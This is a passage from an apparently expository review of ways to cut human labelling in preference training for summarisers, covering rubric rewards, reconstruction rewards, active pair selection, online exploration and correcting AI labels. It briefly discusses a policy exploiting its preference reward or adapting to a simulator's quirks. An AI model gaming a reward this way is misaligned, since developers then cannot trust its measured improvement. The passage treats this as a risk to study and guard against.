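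A compromise is to base a few general criteria on expert judgements and test them before use. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, did this at the investment company Vanguard, for a model that rewrites search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The team turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, each scored 0, 1 or 2 by a judge model, and checked the scores against held-out expert grades before training. The trained model found the right passages up to 6% more often than models trained on simpler rewards. But its reward also included an automatic check of whether the search had found the answer, and summaries have no comparable check.

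For Reddit summaries, OpenAI's instructions to its labelers could serve as a first draft of such criteria, and its published comparisons could be used to test them. But a judge model that passes this test on ordinary summaries may still miss serious errors. The review of legal grading describes three model-written judgments for a Polish professional exam. An examining committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100. A judge model given the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis scored them 85 to 90.

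### Rebuilding the source

Another way to test a summary is to see whether a reader can work out much of the source from it alone, as they should be able to. *SumOne* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) turned this test into a reward for summaries of the long records that AI agents build up while searching the web or writing software. Agents need to shorten these records as they work.

The summariser, a model with 2 billion parameters, condenses the record. The software divides the original into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them. A second, frozen model receives the summary and the visible blocks and tries to write the hidden ones. A judge model then compares each attempt with the original block. It estimates recall, the share of the original that the attempt recovered, and precision, the share of the attempt that the original supports. With *Q* as the average of recall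 plus precision over the hidden blocks, the reward is

$$R = Q - \lambda\,\frac{\text{summary length}}{\text{maximum length}}$$

An omission lowers recall, and an invented detail is likely to lower precision by misleading the second model. The best value of λ was 0.1, so cutting a summary from full length to half length added 0.05 to its score. The shorter summary scored higher overall only if recall and precision together fell by less than that.

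The team also trained the same summariser on a judge's direct rating of each summary, with the same data and length penalty. The table shows how well an agent did with each kind of summary.

| What the agent worked from | Web search score | Coding tasks solved | Score on questions about long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full record | 0.52 | 63% | 0.77 |
| Summaries from the untrained model | 0.29 | 51% | 0.43 |
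| Summaries trained on direct ratings | 0.41 | 54% | 0.36 |
| Summaries trained on reconstruction | 0.48 | 59% | 0.47 |

Reconstruction beat direct rating on all three tests. On questions about long conversations, training on direct ratings even made the summariser worse. Checking a reconstruction against a known text is probably easier for a judge than deciding how good a summary is in general.

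It is less clear that the method would suit summaries written for people. The blocks are hidden at random, so a trivial passage counts as much as the main point, whereas a person wants the trivial passages left out. The reward also does not measure how pleasant the prose is to read. The method still relies on a model judge, though with a narrower task.

### How good are model summaries now?

People preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels to the Reddit reference summaries 79% of the time, and those from the policy trained on human labels 80% of the time. These results don't establish that models passed human writers years ago, because crowd workers in Liu and colleagues' study preferred human summaries to those of five much stronger models. The models also ranked the human summaries higher, between 70% and 95% of the time.

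The sources were harder to summarise than Reddit posts and included very long texts, scientific papers, groups of news articles and European laws in 24 languages. Because the models might have seen the human summaries in training, the team also collected newly written ones. With these, the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew.

Four automatic fact-checkers, which split each summary into claims and looked for outside evidence, also scored the human summaries higher, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average. When only the source counted as evidence, the human summaries of scientific papers scored below the models' average. Their scores recovered once outside evidence counted, which suggests the writers had added true background, much as the BBC's journalists had.

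The models wrote more uniformly than people, with a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences. They followed the order of the source more closely and shortened the text less. This may be why readers found some of the models more coherent.

The results probably differ from the Reddit results mostly because a TL;DR is easier to beat than this study's human summaries. The gap may also have narrowed with newer models. The models could recognise when a summary was better than their own, which is encouraging for RLAIF because a policy could learn from their rankings. But the study averaged four judges' rankings over many summaries, whereas a judge producing a training label has to pick the better of two summaries that may both come from the same model.

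## How few human rankings are enough?

Researchers have tried to reduce the number of human judgments they need by choosing which pairs people compare, sending people only the pairs that a language model probably got wrong, extending old judgments to new data, and asking for written comments instead of choices. Several teams report needing a tenth of the usual labels or fewer. In most of their experiments, however, a model or an old dataset took the place of human labellers.

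### Which pairs are worth a label

A human comparison adds little if the reward model can already predict which summary the person will prefer. Uncertainty-based selection, a form of active learning, therefore estimates how well the existing labels determine the reward model's prediction for each pair, and sends people the pairs where another label should help most. An ensemble of reward models can provide this estimate, because the models' predictions differ most on the pairs where the existing labels determine them least.

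The table shows invented estimates for three pairs of summaries. A positive gap means that summary A is better.

| Pair | Estimated score gap | Plausible range of the gap | Chance that a labeler picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.0 to 4.0 | 73% to 98% |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.5 to 1.1 | 38% to 75% |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 48% to 57% |

A rule that looks for the widest range would pick pair 1, although A is almost certainly better there. A rule that looks for the smallest estimated gap would pick pair 3, where people are split almost evenly and one more choice is close to a coin toss. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for pairs like the second. Their rule picks the pair whose range has to shrink most before it excludes zero:

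$$\text{remaining uncertainty} = \text{half the width of the range} - |\text{estimated gap}|$$

This gives −1.0 for pair 1, 0.5 for pair 2 and 0.1 for pair 3.

The saving can be large if only a few pairs are hard. Zhao and Jun consider *d* unrelated kinds of pair, where one kind has a small true gap ε and the rest have a gap of 1. Picking the widest range spreads the labels almost evenly, so every kind gets about as many as the hardest one needs, and the total grows like *d*/ε². Their rule soon stops choosing the easy kinds, so the total grows like *d* + 1/ε². With *d* = 100 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, picking the widest range takes 10,000 labels and their rule takes 200.

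They also tested the rule on Anthropic's dataset of human choices between chatbot answers. With this rule, the reward model predicted held-out choices better than it did with random selection or four other methods, on average over 50 runs. But they trained only a linear scoring head on a frozen 2-billion-parameter model, and they leave open how much a reward model trained this way would improve a policy.

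### Choosing pairs while the policy learns

The largest reported saving comes from Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. The team, at Google DeepMind, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on a broad mix of requests that included summarisation. It updated both the reward model and the policy as labels arrived, in rounds of 64 prompts:

1. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, which make 120 possible pairs.
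2. An ensemble of 100 small scoring heads, all attached to the reward model's main network, predicted who would win each pair. The software picked the pair on which the predicted probabilities varied most.
3. A simulated person chose between the two answers.
4. The reward model trained on the new choices. The policy then trained on the reward model's predictions, including predictions for a further 64 prompts that had no labels.

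In the table of three pairs, this method would probably also pick the second pair, because its probabilities cover the widest range. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to decide whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between them would reveal almost nothing about what people want. The pair with the most variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

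The team trained the policy using a signal for each answer, equal to its predicted chance of beating its rival minus one half. An answer with a 70% chance of winning gets a signal of 0.2, and its rival gets −0.2. Earlier online methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. The team prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to every signal. With a constant of 0.05, the two signals would be 0.25 and −0.15, so training would raise the better answer's probability more strongly than it lowered the worse one's. The paper shows that this works but doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that lowering an answer's probability doesn't control which other answers become more likely, a weakness that DPO shares.

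With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this policy matched one trained offline on 200,000. At $0.67 per comparison, that would cut the cost from $134,000 to less than $13,400.

Choosing informative pairs accounts for only part of the gain. The offline method's reward model learned only from choices between answers written by the starting model. Collecting choices online produced a much better policy than the offline method even when the team picked the pairs at random. So did retraining from scratch after every 25,600 choices, which is closer to OpenAI's practice of collecting labels in batches. A team that already collects choices in batches would therefore reduce the number it needs by less than tenfold if it switched to the online method.

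Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices would match a billion offline ones. They fitted a curve to each method's win rate and extrapolated both curves. A billion choices is 5,000 times as many as the offline policy had, so the projection depends heavily on the formula chosen for the curve. The law relating data to the KL budget, which other researchers fitted to fixed datasets, has a different form.

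All of these choices came from a simulator rather than people. The simulator was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It drew each choice at random from Bradley-Terry probabilities, so its mistakes were independent. Real labelers share habits, such as the preference for copied sentences in 2019, and a method that learns quickly from few labels may also pick up those habits quickly. The simulator also evaluated the finished policies, so adapting to its quirks would have counted as improvement.

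Using real labelers would also slow the method down. Collecting twenty thousand choices in rounds of 64 would take more than 300 rounds, and each has to finish before the next can start. Ten people taking 2.8 minutes per comparison would need 18 minutes for a round, and nobody would have time to check their work before the policy trained on it. Ziegler and colleagues had that problem with online collection.

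### Close calls or clear differences

The best pairs of answers for training a reward model may not be the best for training a policy. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of choosing pairs. Thirty open models answered each of about 60,000 requests, and each method selected two of the answers to each request. The team used the resulting comparisons to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table gives the average gain for seven of the methods on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

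| How the pair was chosen | Answers judged per request | Gain of the DPO policy | Gain of the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| The most uncertain pair | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers that might each be the best | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| The pair with the largest plausible difference | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| One answer that might be the best and one that might be the worst | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
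| The best and worst after judging every answer | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| A large model's answer and a small model's, without judging | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The team treats differences below 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as noise. For DPO, picking the most uncertain pairs was clearly worse than picking at random, and picking pairs with a large expected difference was far better. With either of the two methods that do this, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs trained a better policy than 60,000 random ones. Reward models benefited less and needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

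Melikidze and colleagues explain that comparing two similar answers gives a noisy signal, while comparing a good answer with a much worse one shows the policy clearly what to do more of. This fits the earlier finding that adding near-ties to the Reddit comparisons made DPO worse. Zhao and Jun recommend near-ties because they have a different aim. They want to order every pair correctly, and the remaining mistakes are in the near-ties.

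The method in the last row of the table uses no judgments. It assumes that an answer from Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model is better than one from its 0.6-billion-parameter model. It produced the best DPO policy, though mostly because of that policy's score on one chat benchmark. The same pairs produced a poor reward model and worked much less well with two alternatives to DPO. They can teach a policy to write more like a strong model, but they contain no information about where that model falls short of what people want.

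A large language model made all the other judgments in this experiment by rating answers from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Pairs with clear differences might suit human labelers too, since OpenAI's labelers agreed more often when two summaries differed more in quality. But the method requires more computation to reduce the number of labels. It generates 30 answers to each of 60,000 requests, or 1.8 million in total, and people or models judge only a small share of them.

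### Sending only the hard pairs to people

Language models already label most pairs of summaries as people would. If a team could find the pairs they get wrong, it could pay people to judge only those. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for them in the scores of a reward model trained on the language model's labels:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair. For Reddit summaries, its prompt includes the six qualities that OpenAI had listed for its labelers.
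2. A reward model trains on these labels and then scores the same pairs. For each pair, the software subtracts the score of the summary that GPT-4o rejected from the score of the one it chose, and sorts the pairs by the result.
3. A large positive gap suggests that the label is right. A strongly negative gap suggests that it is wrong, so the software reverses the label without asking anyone.
4. People judge a batch of pairs from the region just above the reversed ones, where the gaps are small or slightly negative.
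5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels with the safest gaps. Steps 2 to 5 then repeat.
6. The final reward model labels the whole dataset.

The method relies on GPT-4o's correct labels following a pattern that the reward model can learn, so that occasional mistakes conflict with it. If GPT-4o always ranks padded summaries higher, the reward model learns that too, and the wrong labels get large positive gaps. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check a few of the apparently safe pairs, fewer than 0.1% of the data, or at most 93 pairs for the Reddit summaries. If 5% of those involved padding, as in the earlier example, people would see about five.

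The team ran the rounds on a random quarter of each dataset. In each round, people labelled 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the full dataset. Once people had labelled 7% of the Reddit comparisons, about 6,500, the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs had risen from 78.8% to 88.0%. On Anthropic's dialogue data, it rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with 6% labelled. The team reports that these results are comparable to training on all the human labels. Labelling the same number of random pairs barely helped. In a separate test on the Reddit summaries with GPT-4o mini as the labelling model, five rounds raised accuracy from 74.7% to 83.7% with human labels, but only to 75.2% without them.

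Next, the team trained 3-billion-parameter policies with DPO and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their output with the supervised model's.

| Labels used for training | Win rate, Reddit summaries | Win rate, dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 59.2% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 59.8% | 52.5% |
| RLTHF | 62.3% | 58.1% |
| Human labels for every pair | 60.2% | 55.7% |

With 4,000 test cases, each figure has a standard error of about 0.8 points. On summaries, human labels beat GPT-4o's by one point, which could be chance, so the method had little human advantage to recover. The dialogue results are stronger evidence, because GPT-4o's labels alone did much worse there.

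The human corrections are the weakest part of the study. According to the paper's appendix, they came from the existing datasets, which the team had first altered. The team trained a reward model on all the human labels and reversed every label that did not match the model's prediction, which was 20% of the Reddit labels and 25% of the dialogue labels. It then treated the altered labels as the truth in every experiment, for both training and testing.

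Xu and colleagues altered the labels because many of the originals were probably mistakes, and policies trained on the altered labels won more often (60.2% against 59.4% on summaries, and 55.7% against 51.0% on dialogue). But the 7% of labels therefore came from a source that had already learned from all of them. The change also made the labels unusually easy to predict. A reward model reached 88% accuracy, far above the 72% rate at which two of OpenAI's trained labelers agreed.

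New labels from real people would be least reliable on the pairs that this method sends to people. Suppose GPT-4o labels half of the hard pairs correctly. Perfect human labels would raise that to 100%, but OpenAI's weaker labelers agreed on close pairs only about 65% of the time, and labels with that accuracy would raise it only to 65%. Taking three votes on each pair would raise it to 72% but triple the human share from 7% to 21%. The method may still save a lot of labour, but the experiment doesn't establish how much.

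### Making old judgments cover new pairs

Human judgments can also guide the labeling of pairs that people never see. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, the source of the earlier comparison of quick and careful annotation, Liu and colleagues applied this to 40 million public preference pairs, mostly about chatbot answers.

In the first stage, which had eight rounds, annotators verified a set of pairs using search engines and AI assistants. The current reward model then predicted those human choices. Where it was wrong or unsure, the software retrieved similar pairs that nobody had verified. If *p* is the probability that the reward model gave to the human choice, the number retrieved was

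$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1 - p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A wrong prediction brought in eight new pairs, a weak correct one with *p* = 0.6 brought in four, and a confident one with *p* = 0.95 brought in one. Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-verified pairs in their prompts as examples. Each human judgment thus helped both to locate a weakness in the reward model and to produce labels for correcting it.

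In the second stage, which involved no people, the team trained a separate reward model on only the human-verified pairs. The team kept a public pair's original label only if this model agreed with it and either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage also agreed. The team then trained the final reward models on the 26 million pairs that remained.

Human guidance made a clear difference. In an early version of the project, eight rounds of filtering with human guidance raised the reward model's average benchmark score from 71.0 to 79.0, while filtering by language models and the reward model, without human examples, reached only 74.2. When the team reversed the labels of rejected pairs and put them back, the scores were 83.0 with human guidance and 74.5 without. People who checked samples from the second stage agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and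 92% of those it had reversed. With two older reward models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%.

It is unclear how many human judgments this took. The paper says that people fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, but it also says that annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 judgments a week for about nine months, which comes to between 78,000 and 117,000. At the stated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 each, those judgments would have cost between $8,000 and $82,000 in total. If the number is about 100,000, each judgment supported about 260 training pairs. That is still more judgments than the 64,832 comparisons in OpenAI's whole training set, although they cover a much wider range of tasks than summarising.

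Human labels are harder to extend this way when the question is subjective. The annotators gave priority to pairs with an objective answer and discarded pairs they couldn't decide. In a test on the human-verified pairs, language models given similar human examples matched 93% of the labels on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones. People without AI tools matched 81% and 76%, but this comparison is unfair to them because the annotators had used AI tools to make the labels. Judging which of two accurate summaries better captures the point of a post is closer to a subjective question.

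### Buying no new judgments at all

A team can also rely entirely on what others have published. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Amazon team trained a 106-billion-parameter open model in eight stages, using public data and open-source components, without paying for new human annotation. The last stage, reinforcement learning on preferences, raised the model's win rate on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, from 83.1% to 89.1%. On creative writing, the win rate rose from 38.6% to 53.0%, still below the 60.3% of the version trained by the model's original developer.

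The team put this stage last to give the policy less time to exploit the preference reward, which is easier to exploit than a program that checks answers. This was sensible, but the team could not ask anyone whether the policy had found a fault in the reward. Teams that reuse public data or reward models also adopt the standards of labelers they never instructed. A hospital that wants summaries to always mention allergies, for example, can't assume that those labelers cared about them.

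### Asking for comments instead of choices

A labeler who rejects a summary usually knows what is wrong with it, but a comparison doesn't record the reason. A comment such as "say that this is the writer's first date ever" identifies the fault and how to fix it, whereas OpenAI's average label carried less than a fifth of a bit of information.

Scheurer and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 using 100 written comments about its summaries of Reddit posts. For each comment, the model produced many revised summaries, and software kept the one closest in meaning to the comment. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 to write the chosen revisions directly from the posts. Human judges preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, plus or minus five percentage points.

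If that margin is a standard error, it implies about 100 comparisons, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 61%. The result also depended on a model that could act on a comment, and in the team's synthetic tests only the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, did so accurately. Such a model can probably already write good summaries, and 100 examples may mainly show it which kind to write.

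Even at ten minutes each, 100 written comments would take only about 17 hours. But the revisions just give the policy examples to imitate. They don't provide a score for new summaries, so they can't support best-of-N or reinforcement learning. In a larger 2023 study, the same group found that learning from comments and comparisons together worked better than learning from either alone, and the combination produced human-level summaries.

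More recent projects use written judgments mainly to instruct a model that does the judging. One example is the Vanguard team's four criteria, which it drew from experts' explanations. In the Skywork project, language models wrote guidelines for judging each pair, and annotators corrected the guidelines for the pairs they verified. The corrected guidelines then went into the prompts for labeling similar pairs, so one comment, good or bad, can affect thousands of labels. Asghari and colleagues suggest a further step, in which a model explains why it prefers one answer and a person checks the explanation.

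### What people still have to provide

These approaches require different kinds of human work, so the number of judgments is only a rough guide to their cost.

| Approach | What people have to provide | Amount in the experiment | Source of the judgments in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing uncertain pairs during training | Quick comparisons, available throughout training | Under 20,000 | A Gemini-based simulator |
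| Choosing pairs with clear differences | Ordinary comparisons | 5,000 to 10,000 | A language model |
| Correcting AI labels | Comparisons of the hardest pairs | About 6,500 for Reddit summaries | Old human labels, a fifth of them reversed |
| Extending verified judgments | Careful judgments, with research where needed | Roughly 80,000 to 500,000 | Trained annotators |
| Reusing public data and components | Nothing new | None | Earlier projects |
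| Written comments | An explanation of what to change | 100 | People |

The experiments that collected new human judgments include both the largest number of judgments in the table and nearly the smallest. They differ mainly in their aims. Liu and colleagues wanted a reward model that could score answers to almost any request, while Scheurer and colleagues wanted one capable model to write one kind of summary. A team with the second aim can probably manage with hundreds of human judgments, though only one small test supports this directly.

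Whichever approach a team takes, it also needs people to judge the finished summaries. Measuring a win rate near 50% with a standard error of 2.5 points takes 400 comparisons, four times the number of comments that Scheurer and colleagues used for training. The team has to collect these comparisons afresh, using the new policy's summaries. If it uses them to decide when to stop training or which version to keep, it needs another set for the final test.
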